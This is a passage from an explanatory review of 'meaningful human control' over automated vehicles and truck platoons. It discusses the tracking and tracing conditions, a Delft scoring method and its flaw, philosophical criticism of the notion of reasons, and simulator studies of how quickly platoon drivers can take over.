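The two platoon entries in the last column are extrapolations from experiments on cars. Researchers could easily test them by rewriting Robyn's story for a convoy and asking participants to divide the blame among a lead driver, a following driver, the haulier and the developer.

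## Testing whether a person is meaningfully in control

Experiments on blame show whom people hold responsible for a crash, but that person may have been unable to prevent it. The research group at Delft has proposed a test for what it calls meaningful human control. A system passes if it responds to relevant human reasons and if its behaviour can be traced to a person who is fit to answer for it.

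### From weapons to vehicles

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) cites a 2013 paper by the campaign group Article 36 as an early source. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) describes a 2015 call by scientists, entrepreneurs and campaigners to ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. The idea is that merely having a person somewhere in the chain of decisions may not prevent mistakes or make anyone accountable for them.

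People adopted the term "meaningful human control" before they agreed on what it meant. By 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two specialists in military technology, were already criticising it for having no settled meaning and no clear way to put it into practice. According to Calvert's review, most sides do accept some basic demands, such as predictable technology, accurate information for the user and a chance to act in time.

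In their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what makes human control meaningful. They began with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action if the mental process behind it enables them to recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances and act on them in at least some. A hypnotised thief lacks this control, because no reason against stealing would have made a difference.

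Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to whole systems of people, machines and institutions. For a platoon, the system includes the trucks, their drivers, the road signs, the traffic rules and the company that chose the headway.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, state the two conditions from the 2018 account as follows:

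- **Tracking:** the system must be able to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people to act or to refrain from acting.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the system's design or use must be able to understand what the system can do and, at the same time, appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Tracking concerns what a system would do across a range of situations. If a truck stops before a barrier because its engineers wanted it to avoid obstacles, it should also stop for a fallen tree or a stationary car. If the truck stops because its engine has failed, it is not tracking anyone's reasons, even though the outcome is the same.

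Tracing concerns people's abilities. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) require a person to know how the system works and to have the practical skill to use it. A following driver who has memorised the manual but cannot brake in time meets only the first requirement.

Tracing also requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a case in which these are split between a manufacturer and a driver. The manufacturer knows the limits of its software but uses the terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver, who accepts it but overestimates the software. As a result, neither of them satisfies the tracing requirement.

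Both conditions are matters of degree, and different people can satisfy them to different extents.

### Why a hand on the wheel is neither enough nor necessary

Meaningful human control is stricter than operational control because it takes more than sitting at the controls. Calvert and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that drivers can have their hands on the wheel and still not understand what their vehicle is doing.

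*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applied both conditions to three crashes. A Tesla was in a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California that May. All three cars had someone in the driver's seat.

The Uber crash is the clearest case. The software detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car had to brake. But its emergency braking was disabled, the system could not alert the operator that braking was necessary, and the operator was distracted. The car therefore did not respond to the obvious human reason to stop, and the operator meant to compensate for this had little chance of doing so.

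Calvert and colleagues conclude that all three cars failed the tracking condition because they did not brake suitably. They also find that nobody satisfied the tracing condition. The drivers could not monitor as well as their role demanded. The designers knew the limits of their systems but did not seem to see themselves as responsible, since their companies relied on disclaimers.

The verdict on the designers is the weakest part of this analysis. A disclaimer is a legal tactic and reveals little about what an engineer believes. The analysis also risks treating every crash as proof that tracking failed, although Calvert and colleagues themselves write that an accident need not indicate a loss of control. To show that tracking failed, an analyst would have to say beforehand which situations the car should handle.

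In another respect the standard is looser than operational control, because nobody needs to steer and supervising can be enough. Calvert and colleagues went further in 2018, arguing that a highly automated vehicle could in principle be under meaningful human control without direct supervision, provided it reliably followed human reasons. A following truck with no one in it could therefore meet the standard while a truck with a driver fails. Having a person in the cab helps meet the standard only if that person adds some ability or understanding that the system would otherwise lack.

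### Proximal and distal reasons

A platoon has to respond to many reasons at once, from a driver's wish to brake to a society's wish for safe roads. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange these reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour they explain. Distal reasons are more complex, usually arise earlier and take effect through proximal ones. The table applies the scale to a platoon.

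| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | The person driving |
| Manoeuvre | Leave room for a merging car | The lead driver |
| Plan | Reach the port by noon | The drivers and the haulage company |
| Rule | Keep to the speed limit | Lawmakers and traffic authorities |
| Value | Do not injure people | Society at large |

Several reasons can explain the same movement. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, or to go to bed early and work well the next day. The scale from proximal to distal reasons is also relative. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, the command takes about 14 minutes to take effect, but the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason involved.

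The scale helps to explain what was missing in the 2016 Tesla crash. The car was built to respond to its driver's proximal reasons, and would have slowed down if he had touched the brake. He also had a distal reason, to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a car responsive to that reason would have detected that he was ignoring its warnings, slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

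They also give a simple policy for handling conflicts between reasons. The system ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal of those that remain. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past the scene of an accident where the law requires him to help. Because the law's reason is more distal than his, his car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest.

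Many people would find such a car intolerable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating it, and accept that a different policy could give the driver's own wishes more weight. But the story shows that a driver can lose all operational control while the system, by this test, remains under the control of other people, in this case the lawmakers.

### The Rotterdam convoy, driver by driver

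In the story, John leads his platoon past the signposted exit for the port of Rotterdam without telling anyone. Whether a person counts as meaningfully in control in this case depends heavily on the test used. The table follows the 2018 analysis by Calvert and colleagues.

| Test | John | Followers who broke away | Followers who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Yes, of the first truck | Yes, once they took the wheel | Yes according to Mr Bos, because the wheel worked |
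| Tracking of immediate intentions | Yes | Yes, the truck turned when they steered | The truck would have turned, but they did not try to steer |
| Tracking of plans | Yes, the platoon followed his plan to skip the exit | No, the truck would have passed the exit if they had done nothing | No, the truck passed the exit although they meant to take it |
| Tracing | Yes, by assumption: he knew that his truck set the route and that he would answer for it | Probably: they knew that steering worked and that they might be blamed | They knew about as much as the drivers who broke away |
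| Verdict | In meaningful control of the platoon | Not in meaningful control of their trucks | Not in meaningful control, so not fully responsible for the route |

The verdict on the drivers who broke away is surprising, since they got where they wanted to go, but it follows from the way tracking works. Their trucks had the same design as those that drove on, and neither group's trucks would have taken the exit without help. Looking up at the right moment did not make a driver's truck any better at tracking the driver's plans.

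This takes luck out of the assessment, but it also ignores effort, so a driver who watched the signs and one who slept get the same verdict. Calvert and colleagues note that control is only one of the conditions for responsibility, so Mr Bos's complaint against the driver who slept could still be valid.

The verdict on John is open to question because the original formulation, which Calvert and colleagues quote, requires a system to respond to all the relevant reasons of all the relevant people. This platoon did not respond to the plans of the drivers in the following vehicles, so it failed as a whole. Yet John was in meaningful control of it, because it responded to him. The first verdict concerns whether the system tracks everyone it should, which a regulator wants to know when deciding whether to approve a platoon. The second concerns whose reasons the system actually followed, which matters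 to someone investigating a late delivery.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's policy for conflicts might not have saved the delivery either. John was still heading for the port, but by the next exit. His plan conflicted with the company's only because the detour went badly, and a truck would have had to predict this to determine that it should stop following him.

### Scoring the tracing condition

The Delft group has also turned tracing into a score. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the method, which they call an evaluation cascade. It works as follows:

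1. List everyone who might exert control, such as drivers, designers and remote staff.
2. Score each of them on a six-point scale, from 0 to 5, for four aspects: (A) how far they exert operational control, (B) how far a person is involved, (C) how well that person can understand and use the system, and (D) how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it.
3. For each aspect, keep the highest score that anyone achieved.
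4. Work down from A to D. At each step, compare the highest score for that aspect with the result carried down from the step before, and carry the lower number forward.
5. The number left at D is the final score.

If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the highest scores for the four aspects, the final score is the smallest of them, min(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*). The order of the steps shows where the score drops but does not change the result.

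In the published example, a car that either a person or software can drive scores 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement and 2 for each of the other aspects. Its final score is 2 out of 5. The first two scores apparently refer to the automated driving system, so software can count as the operator.

In this example, the driver of a following truck has a headway of 0.6 seconds and a trailer blocking the view ahead. **All the scores in this table are invented.** The software receives 5 for operating the truck. The driver is alert and knows that people will hold them responsible, but cannot brake in time to prevent a collision. The last two columns show the result if the analyst adds one of the software's engineers, who understands the software perfectly but thinks crashes are the driver's responsibility.

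| Aspect | Driver's score | Result carried down, driver only | Engineer's score | Result carried down, both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 (the software's score) | 5 | 5 (the software's score) | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C. Understanding and using the system | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Understanding moral responsibility | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The score is 1 out of 5 when only the driver is considered. Adding the engineer raises it to 4, although neither person has both the ability and the sense of responsibility. The scoring method therefore gives a higher score to the same division between manufacturer and driver that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warned about.

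This happens because the method first takes the best score anyone gets on each aspect, then the worst of those scores, so it can combine several people into one ideal controller. A version closer to the tracing condition would first take each person's worst score, then the best of those. With the numbers above, the driver and the engineer would both get 1, and so would the truck.

A defender could reply that a group can satisfy the tracing condition together, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow. This is reasonable for a design team whose members talk to each other, but much less plausible for a driver and an engineer who have never met.

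Even after this repair, the four separate scores are more useful than the total because they show what needs to change. A driver may score 1 for lack of training, which requires a course, or because the headway is too short, which requires a different truck.

### From the conditions to a design

The score identifies a problem but not how to build a better system. *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2023), by Cavalcante Siebert and co-authors, most of them at Delft, proposes four properties that designers can aim for. The platoon examples below are added for illustration.

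- **An explicit moral domain.** Designers should define the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate, in addition to the usual limits on roads and weather. A platoon's designers might specify whether it may hold its short headways beside a school bus.
- **Compatible representations.** People and software need appropriate and mutually compatible pictures of the situation. A following driver should not believe that the software will change lanes when it has no such ability.
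- **Responsibility in proportion to control.** A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A following driver who cannot prevent an emergency collision should not answer for one.
- **Explicit links to responsible people.** Each action of the software should connect to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. If a truck brakes late, the company should be able to find out who approved the braking rule.

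The demand that a driver's responsibility be proportionate to their control bears most directly on accountability, because it rules out the moral crumple zone, in which a driver is blamed for something they had little control over. A company can meet this demand by giving the driver more control or by assigning some of the driver's responsibility to someone else. For events that last half a second, only reassigning responsibility is possible.

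Calvert's 2025 framework covers more ground. He reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts and derived nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others ask designers to:

- distinguish people close to the operation from more distant ones;
- examine the whole system;
- use the standard both to design systems and to evaluate them;
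- keep improving the technology and the people who use it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how people and machines share control;
- include backups in case something fails.

The framework places everyone in layers around the technology. For a platoon, the innermost layer would contain the trucks' software, the drivers and any remote supervisor. The next layer would contain the manufacturers, the people who train drivers, and the road with its other users. The outermost layer contains lawmakers, regulators and society. Drivers and some software improve through experience, and the outer layers also improve them deliberately through training, updates or new rules.

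This is useful as a checklist because it would stop a company from analysing the driver and forgetting the trainer, but it does not establish how much responsibility each person should bear. Adding backups also goes beyond the original theory, as Calvert acknowledges. He argues that the concept can include rival proposals too, such as certifying systems and their operators. Missy Cummings favours certification because people make mistakes and machines do some tasks better. If the concept includes every alternative, it becomes harder to name a safe system that would fail the test, or a critic who disagrees with it.

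### Facts or intentions: Veluwenkamp's criticism

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) criticises how the word "reasons" is used and distinguishes two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as the belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the fact that it will rain. If the forecast is wrong, someone can have a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative reason.

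In 2018 Calvert and colleagues defined reasons as any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, including intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory's appeal comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account, which only works with normative reasons. An addict who cannot stop taking drugs still responds to a motivating reason, the craving, but has lost the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

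The distinction between motivating and normative reasons reverses the verdict on John in the Rotterdam case. He skipped the exit because of bad experiences there. If it was still the best route that day, he had a motivating reason to avoid it but no normative one. In that case, the platoon tracked John's mistake, and on Veluwenkamp's reading it failed the tracking condition. Yet John still seems the right person to question about the detour.

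Veluwenkamp has a further argument, which is about responsibility. Many moral theories treat all reasons, or most of them, as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce, is the standard example. The argument runs:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
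2. Its defenders give tracking an important role in this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The third step is plausible because different people can have the same reason for wanting the truck to act. For example, the driver, the engineer and the haulier all have reason to want it to stop for a barrier across the lane. If the truck stops, it has responded to a reason they all share, so its stopping does not show that any one of them controls it.

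Veluwenkamp offers three replies. Defenders can insist that some reasons belong to particular people, though this means rejecting several popular moral theories. They can define tracking in terms of motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but then they lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. The third reply, which he prefers, is to use tracking only to judge whether the system behaves well and to use tracing alone to identify who is responsible.

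Tracing works well in John's case. The platoon behaved badly because it followed a poor plan, and John was responsible because he understood how it worked and knew he would have to answer for it. But tracing may also identify an engineer who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it. To choose between John and the engineer, an investigator still has to find out what each did.

Defenders could also reply that jobs give people different duties, a point Veluwenkamp does not discuss. A lead driver has a duty to watch the road ahead that an engineer at a desk does not have, and even a utilitarian can accept this division of labour because it prevents accidents. Tracking could then help to assign responsibility wherever the law or an employer has divided the duties clearly, but who is responsible would depend mostly on that division and less on tracking.

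Later research does not fully account for this criticism. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) cite Veluwenkamp when they define reasons as considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. They then call these reasons "expectations" and look for them in interviews with drivers. A driver's expectations of a car, however, are states of mind and can be mistaken.

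### Whose reasons count when people disagree

Suppose a motorist needs a gap between the second and third trucks in a platoon to join the motorway. The haulage company wants the trucks close together to save fuel, and the lead driver wants to avoid splitting the platoon. The platoon tracks the motorist's reasons if it opens a gap and the company's if it stays closed.

The theory does not specify which people and reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this choice a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it as a process for society that nobody can standardise once and for all. They are right not to claim that philosophy can settle the matter for every road. But nobody can run the test until someone has listed the relevant people and reasons, and the result depends on that list.

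A company that writes its own list of reasons could pass the test by leaving out the motorist's. Veluwenkamp's reading offers some protection because it counts danger to the motorist as a reason for the truck to make room, whether or not the company cares. It does not settle less serious conflicts, such as whether to delay the motorist a few minutes to save a few litres of diesel. An authority could settle these by publishing the list, in order of priority, before a platoon is approved.

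### Control when nobody can intervene

If two trucks are 0.6 seconds apart, software has to handle an emergency stop. The braking rule may perfectly reflect what its designers, the drivers and everyone else on the road would want. People disagree about whether this counts as human control, since nobody could change the outcome once the lead truck had braked.

A positive answer is less strange given the theory's origins in the work of Fischer and Ravizza. They hold that people can control an action in the sense needed for responsibility, even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as the action came from a process of their own that responds to reasons. In a platoon, the corresponding process is the software, which the designers made their own by choosing and testing the rule.

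The comparison is imperfect because people who act on their own reasons are present when they act, whereas a designer may have left the company years before the crash. Some Delft researchers also put more weight on intervention than the original theory does. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, want people to remain able to influence the vehicle or intervene.

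The word "influence" allows a compromise based on timescale. Nobody has to be able to interrupt an emergency stop, but someone should be able to withdraw a braking rule that keeps failing. If a developer went bankrupt and its trucks kept running software that nobody could update, the trucks might track human reasons well at first. They would begin to fail once the law or the road layout changed, and nobody could correct them.

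This supports the idea of control without a driver, but a developer that claims to control an empty truck through its design has to keep monitoring how the design performs and remain able to take the truck off the road.

### Whether many controllers dilute responsibility

Tracking and tracing can identify a lead driver, a haulier, several engineers and a regulator as controllers of one convoy. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that several people can be in control to different degrees. They add that the theory does not cover how much control a person must have to be responsible, or how much that person is then responsible for.

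In principle, a person's responsibility need not shrink as others come to share it. If two engineers each approve a braking rule that they know to be dangerous, both can be fully to blame.

The practical problem is finding the right person. Veluwenkamp distinguishes between whether someone is responsible and whether anyone can tell who it is. When many people have worked on a system, each may be responsible for something even though an outsider cannot establish who did what. Frameworks with more layers make this harder, especially when a layer is as broad as "society", because it does not identify anyone who could explain to a bereaved family what happened.

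A company could reduce the problem by naming a person responsible for each decision instead of one for the whole platoon. One manager would answer for the choice of headway, another for the drivers' training, and the lead driver for the speed and route. The list would be longer than for an ordinary truck, where one person answers for almost everything, but following drivers would answer only for tasks they can perform.

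### Whether anyone can validate the scores

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe their score as a subjective evaluation and report that their group had applied its framework mostly in desk research and simulations. The pandemic stopped a planned study with a large driving simulator. The researchers tested the experimental set-up on themselves, in two studies with one participant each.

Suryana and colleagues have since analysed 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the test version of its Full Self-Driving software on real roads. Tracking fell short when the technology reached its limits, when weather or poor infrastructure interfered, and when technical performance did not satisfy the user. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed safety instructions, how confident they were and which of the two systems they used.

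These findings show that the two conditions can organise what drivers report, but they do not validate the conditions. The researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and the original interviews were not designed around meaningful human control. The team also used the theory to sort the answers, which left little chance for the answers to contradict it. Drivers who overestimate their skill, one of the failures that tracing should detect, will probably also do so in an interview.

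The group's aims have become more modest. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) calls meaningful human control a principle to guide design, not an end-state. That view is sensible for engineers, who can always improve a system, but it does not give a court or licensing authority the threshold it needs.

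Validation would start with several assessors from outside Delft scoring the same platoons without seeing each other's results, to find out whether they agree. Researchers would then check whether drivers with low scores for understanding and using the system do worse when they have to take over.

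## Checking whether platoon drivers can take over in time

Measuring whether a driver can take over before a collision is much easier than measuring whether that driver is meaningfully in control. A company that names a following driver as the fallback should therefore be able to show, before the trucks set off, that the driver would have enough time to take over.

### The takeover check

The check compares the time a driver has with the time a driver needs. *T* is the time from the warning to the last moment at which the driver can still prevent harm. The driver needs a time *p* to perceive the warning and grasp what it means, *m* to move hands and feet back to the controls, and *u* to regain an understanding of the road. The driver can take over in time only if

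*T* > *p* + *m* + *u*

The sum slightly overstates the time a driver needs, because people can look around while moving their hands. If the two overlap completely, the driver needs *p* plus whichever of *m* and *u* is longer.

How long *u* lasts depends on the manoeuvre. A driver who only has to brake needs to know little more than that the truck ahead is slowing, but one changing lanes has to know what is alongside and how fast it is moving. Calvert and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people could need more than 20 seconds to judge other vehicles' speeds relative to their own.

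Suppose a following driver gets the warning the moment the lead truck brakes, and both trucks brake equally hard. If the lead truck stops, *T* is the headway. If it only slows down, the driver has longer, and *T* is the gap divided by the speed lost. The table gives *T* for trucks travelling at 80 km/h.

| What the lead truck does | *T* at a 0.8-second headway (17.8 m) | *T* at a 0.3-second headway (6.7 m) |
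|---|---|---|
| Brakes to a stop | 0.8 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Slows by 36 km/h, then drives on | 1.8 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

*Taking Back the Wheel* (Zhang, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of Twente, reports that truck drivers who had already taken back control needed 1.07 seconds on average to start braking when the truck ahead braked. This is a low estimate of the time a driver needs to take over, because these drivers had no tablet to put down and no seat to adjust. It is still longer than every time in the table except 1.8 seconds.

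Failing the check means that the driver is no use as a backup if the software or the radio link fails when the truck needs to brake. The trucks would not necessarily crash, because the follower's software normally does the braking.

### Takeover times in a truck simulator

Zhang's thesis contains two experiments in a moving truck simulator at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In the first, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, 22 professional drivers sat in the second truck of a two-truck platoon, 0.8 seconds behind the leader. Software controlled the steering and speed. In each trial, the drivers either watched the road for four minutes or spent eight minutes using a hand-held tablet or resting with their eyes closed. A text message and a sound then signalled them to take over, and they pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready.

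The drivers took 4.45 seconds on average to respond, ranging from 1.75 to 11.31. Those who had been watching the road took 2 to 3 seconds, and the others took more than 5. Most of the difference came from the time spent moving rather than noticing. Once their hands had started to move, drivers who had been watching the road needed another 1.7 seconds to press the button, those resting needed 3.5, and those holding a tablet needed 4.6. Six of the resting drivers had leaned back and had to adjust their seats first.

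Zhang repeated the experiment with 22 other drivers and fixed the tablet to the centre console. Drivers using the mounted tablet resumed control 2.8 seconds faster than those who had held one. In both experiments, all the extremely slow takeovers (longer than about 8.6 seconds) came from drivers who had been resting and seemed to have fallen asleep.

Drivers in no hurry would probably take longer than these times. Unlike a driver three hours into a night shift, the participants had practised joining and leaving the platoon, knew that a request would come within minutes, and only had to press a button.

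### Regaining the controls and driving well again

Pressing the button gives the driver control of the truck, but the driver needs more time to return to normal driving. The table shows how long each stage took in Zhang's two experiments.

| Stage | Hand-held tablet experiment | Mounted tablet experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | 4.5 seconds after the request, on average | 3.0 seconds after the request, on average |
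| Lane-keeping and speed become steady | Within 20 seconds of pressing the button | Within 10 to 20 seconds |
| Following distance stops growing | After 90 to 100 seconds | After 50 to 80 seconds, depending on the earlier activity |

Calvert and colleagues summarise the 2019 results as showing that drivers needed upwards of 10 seconds to engage fully in driving. That figure is fair for steering but far too short for following distance.

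The drivers may have recovered their following distance slowly because they chose to fall back gently, rather than because they were confused. They eventually settled at a headway of about 2.7 seconds. To get there from 0.8 seconds, a truck has to drop back about 42 metres, and the drivers slowed by only about one metre per second. Whatever the reason, they were driving by hand for a minute or more at distances chosen for software. In the mounted tablet experiment, drivers who had been watching the road or using the tablet were still following more closely after two minutes than they did in ordinary manual driving.

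Zhang also tested whether drivers could handle a hazard soon after taking over. In some trials the lead truck braked for two seconds, slowing by 36 km/h. Nobody crashed when it braked three seconds after the driver had pressed the button, but when it braked immediately after the press, one driver who had been resting ran into it. The results are encouraging for moderate braking, but they provide little evidence about emergency stops, because the lead truck never stopped.

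A planned handover, such as leaving the platoon at a motorway exit, can easily pass the check if the request comes early enough. In the hand-held tablet experiment, 95% of takeovers took 8.5 seconds or less. Adding 20 seconds for steering and speed to settle gives 28.5 seconds, or about 630 metres at 80 km/h. A company could base its minimum warning distance on a figure like this and add a margin for drivers who have been in the platoon for hours.

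### Why the longest takeover times do not describe emergencies

An often-quoted range for the time drivers need to resume control is 2.8 to 23.8 seconds. Calvert and colleagues attribute it to Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which tested 26 drivers. Zhang reports the range from the same study as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The study used a car simulator and set no time limit, which matters more than the discrepancy. A driver who takes 23.8 seconds under those conditions may take over much faster, perhaps in three seconds, when the car is heading for a barrier.

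The opposite mistake is to use emergency takeover times to plan routine handovers. Zhang notes that urgency makes people take over sooner but can also force them to act before they are ready. A driver who responds quickly may have grabbed the wheel without checking the next lane. In Zhang's analysis of 129 studies, mostly of cars, average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to about 20 seconds, depending on the study and conditions. A takeover time is of little use without a description of what the driver was doing and how much warning there was.

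Eriksson and Stanton do show how much drivers differ. They criticise researchers for designing handovers around the mean or median driver. By definition, a warning that gives the median driver just enough time is too short for about half of all drivers.

Zhang's thesis does include one urgent test in a platoon. The 22 drivers from the hand-held tablet experiment followed at a headway of 0.3 seconds. After about five minutes, they received a warning to take over, and the lead truck swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead. Every driver avoided it.

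This is good evidence that attentive professionals can handle some emergencies, but the short headway did not limit their time, because the lead truck swerved instead of braking. The drivers had several seconds to respond. (Zhang puts this at about 6.5 seconds, although 200 metres at 80 km/h takes 9.) They also had no tablets, and the researchers had told them to pay attention.

Researchers cannot ethically stage such emergencies on public roads, as Calvert and colleagues note, so the evidence comes mainly from simulators. A systematic review from January 2025, *Simulator and on-road testing of truck platooning*, examines both kinds of test to identify the key scenarios and requirements for platooning. Any such list should include an urgent takeover after several hours in a platoon, which none of the experiments described here tested.

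### Attention over a long drive

An eight-minute test can miss problems that arise on longer drives. Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017), in *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, put 24 male truck drivers in a Swedish simulator for three 45-minute drives. In one drive, the drivers used ordinary cruise control. In another, software kept them ten metres behind the truck ahead while they steered, and in the third, the software also steered. At 82 km/h, ten metres is a headway of about 0.44 seconds.

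Drivers reported the highest workload when they steered behind the other truck, although the difference from cruise control fell just short of statistical significance. They also made about eight more steering corrections per minute than with cruise control and wandered more within the lane. Hjälmdahl and colleagues suggest that drivers struggle to steer smoothly when they can see only a few metres of road. Requiring a following driver to steer may therefore make the job harder without making the driver much better informed.

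Full automation was easier but made drivers sleepier, by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale compared with cruise control. Steering seemed to delay sleepiness without preventing it. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because drivers using cruise control had no truck ten metres ahead. The blocked view may therefore have caused some of the sleepiness measured under automation.

Drivers trusted both kinds of platooning less than cruise control. Hjälmdahl and colleagues also conclude that drivers believed, perhaps wrongly, that they were more aware of the situation in a platoon, but this conclusion is doubtful. Drivers gave platooning higher scores for both trust and awareness on the same family of rating scales. The researchers interpreted the higher trust scores as lower trust, but the higher awareness scores as greater awareness. Unless the two scales ran in opposite directions,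 drivers were reporting that they felt less aware.

Drowsiness is not inevitable over this length of time. In 2017, Daniel Heikoop, who later worked on the Delft group's platoon research, and his colleagues ran a simulator study in which people sat in a platoon for 40 minutes. Participants spotted about 95% of red cars when asked to look out for them, but only about 40% when they could do other things, such as eating lunch or using a phone. People can apparently stay attentive for 40 minutes if they have a reason to look, but looking for red cars is more engaging than waiting for a fault that almost never occurs.

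Lead drivers keep a clear view of the road, but as their truck's software takes over more of the driving, they too become monitors, with the added task of watching over the whole platoon.

### When the warning comes late or not at all

The check assumes that the driver receives a clear warning at a known moment. In a platoon, several things can undermine this assumption.

A following driver can rarely see hazards ahead, because the trailer in front fills the windscreen. In ordinary driving, Zhang's participants spent 85% of the time looking at the road ahead. Behind a normal trailer at a headway of 0.3 seconds, this fell to 62%, even though the researchers had told them to be attentive. Much of the rest of the time they looked out of the left-hand window. That window showed them more of the traffic than the windscreen did, so looking there was hardly negligent. But a driver with such a restricted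 view is unlikely to notice a hazard before the software does.

Drivers can also lose track of who is driving, a problem known as mode confusion. If the lane markings disappear, one driver may take the wheel at once, while another waits to see what the software does. If the software has already handed over control and the driver is still waiting, nobody is steering. Calvert and colleagues consider this potentially one of the most dangerous situations in platooning.

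Zhang's mounted tablet experiment shows a small sign of the problem, because in three trials drivers started driving by hand before pressing the button that gave them control. Zhang excluded these trials from the takeover times because the drivers had not followed the instructions. That is reasonable for measuring takeover times, but outside a laboratory, a safety engineer would be most interested in these cases.

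Missing lane markings can also cause what Calvert and colleagues call "flickering", in which a truck briefly leaves its operational design domain and returns. A truck at 80 km/h crosses a 50-metre unmarked stretch in 2.25 seconds. A driver who was watching the road takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to a request to take over, and so may take control just as the software can handle the road again. If markings are missing in several patches, each patch can trigger another request. Drivers who receive many pointless requests will probably learn to ignore them.

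The most serious case is a system that leaves its domain without detecting it, because it sends no warning. The driver's time to take over then starts only when the driver notices the danger. In a following truck with a blocked view, that may be when the trailer ahead swerves or its brake lights come on.

### Shared steering and the feeling of control

If drivers respond poorly after sitting idle, one answer is to keep their hands on the wheel and let them steer together with the software. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested this idea at Delft. The study, published in May 2026, compared two ways of dividing the steering in a simulated car:

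- In shared steering, the driver and the software both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the driver can feel what the software is trying to do.
- In switched control, only one of them steers at a time. The software gives way when the driver turns the wheel hard enough, then gradually takes over again after the driver has eased off for more than a second.

The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets and drove without pedals along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. Once in every automated drive, the software failed to recognise a motorcyclist and steered towards the rider without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might fail and that they would have to step in. Each person completed four drives in each mode and rated several statements after every drive, including one about whether they had felt sufficiently in control.

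Participants reacted faster with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. They also came less close to hitting the motorcyclist, as measured by time to collision, and used less force on the wheel. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared steering, they timed when the driver's force began to oppose the software's. With switched control, they timed when the driver gained authority over the steering. The longer time to collision is better evidence for shared steering, because it does not depend on how they defined a reaction.

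Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people who reacted faster would feel more in control.

The researchers consider whether drivers who felt in control became complacent and so reacted late. They doubt it because shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But this does not rule complacency out, because shared steering could make everyone faster and more confident while the most confident drivers within each mode still reacted last. The statistical model already adjusts for steering mode, so the link between slow reactions and feeling in control holds when the mode stays the same.

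George and colleagues also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. A driver who barely avoids the motorcyclist would then feel more in control than one who nudges the wheel in good time and feels that they did very little. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study was limited to participants aged 23 to 36 from the university's own student and research community. The software was deliberately simple, and switched control had no audible takeover request, which a commercial system would probably include. The data supported only one of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, and the link between reaction time and control was the opposite of what was predicted. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method rather than as general findings about drivers.

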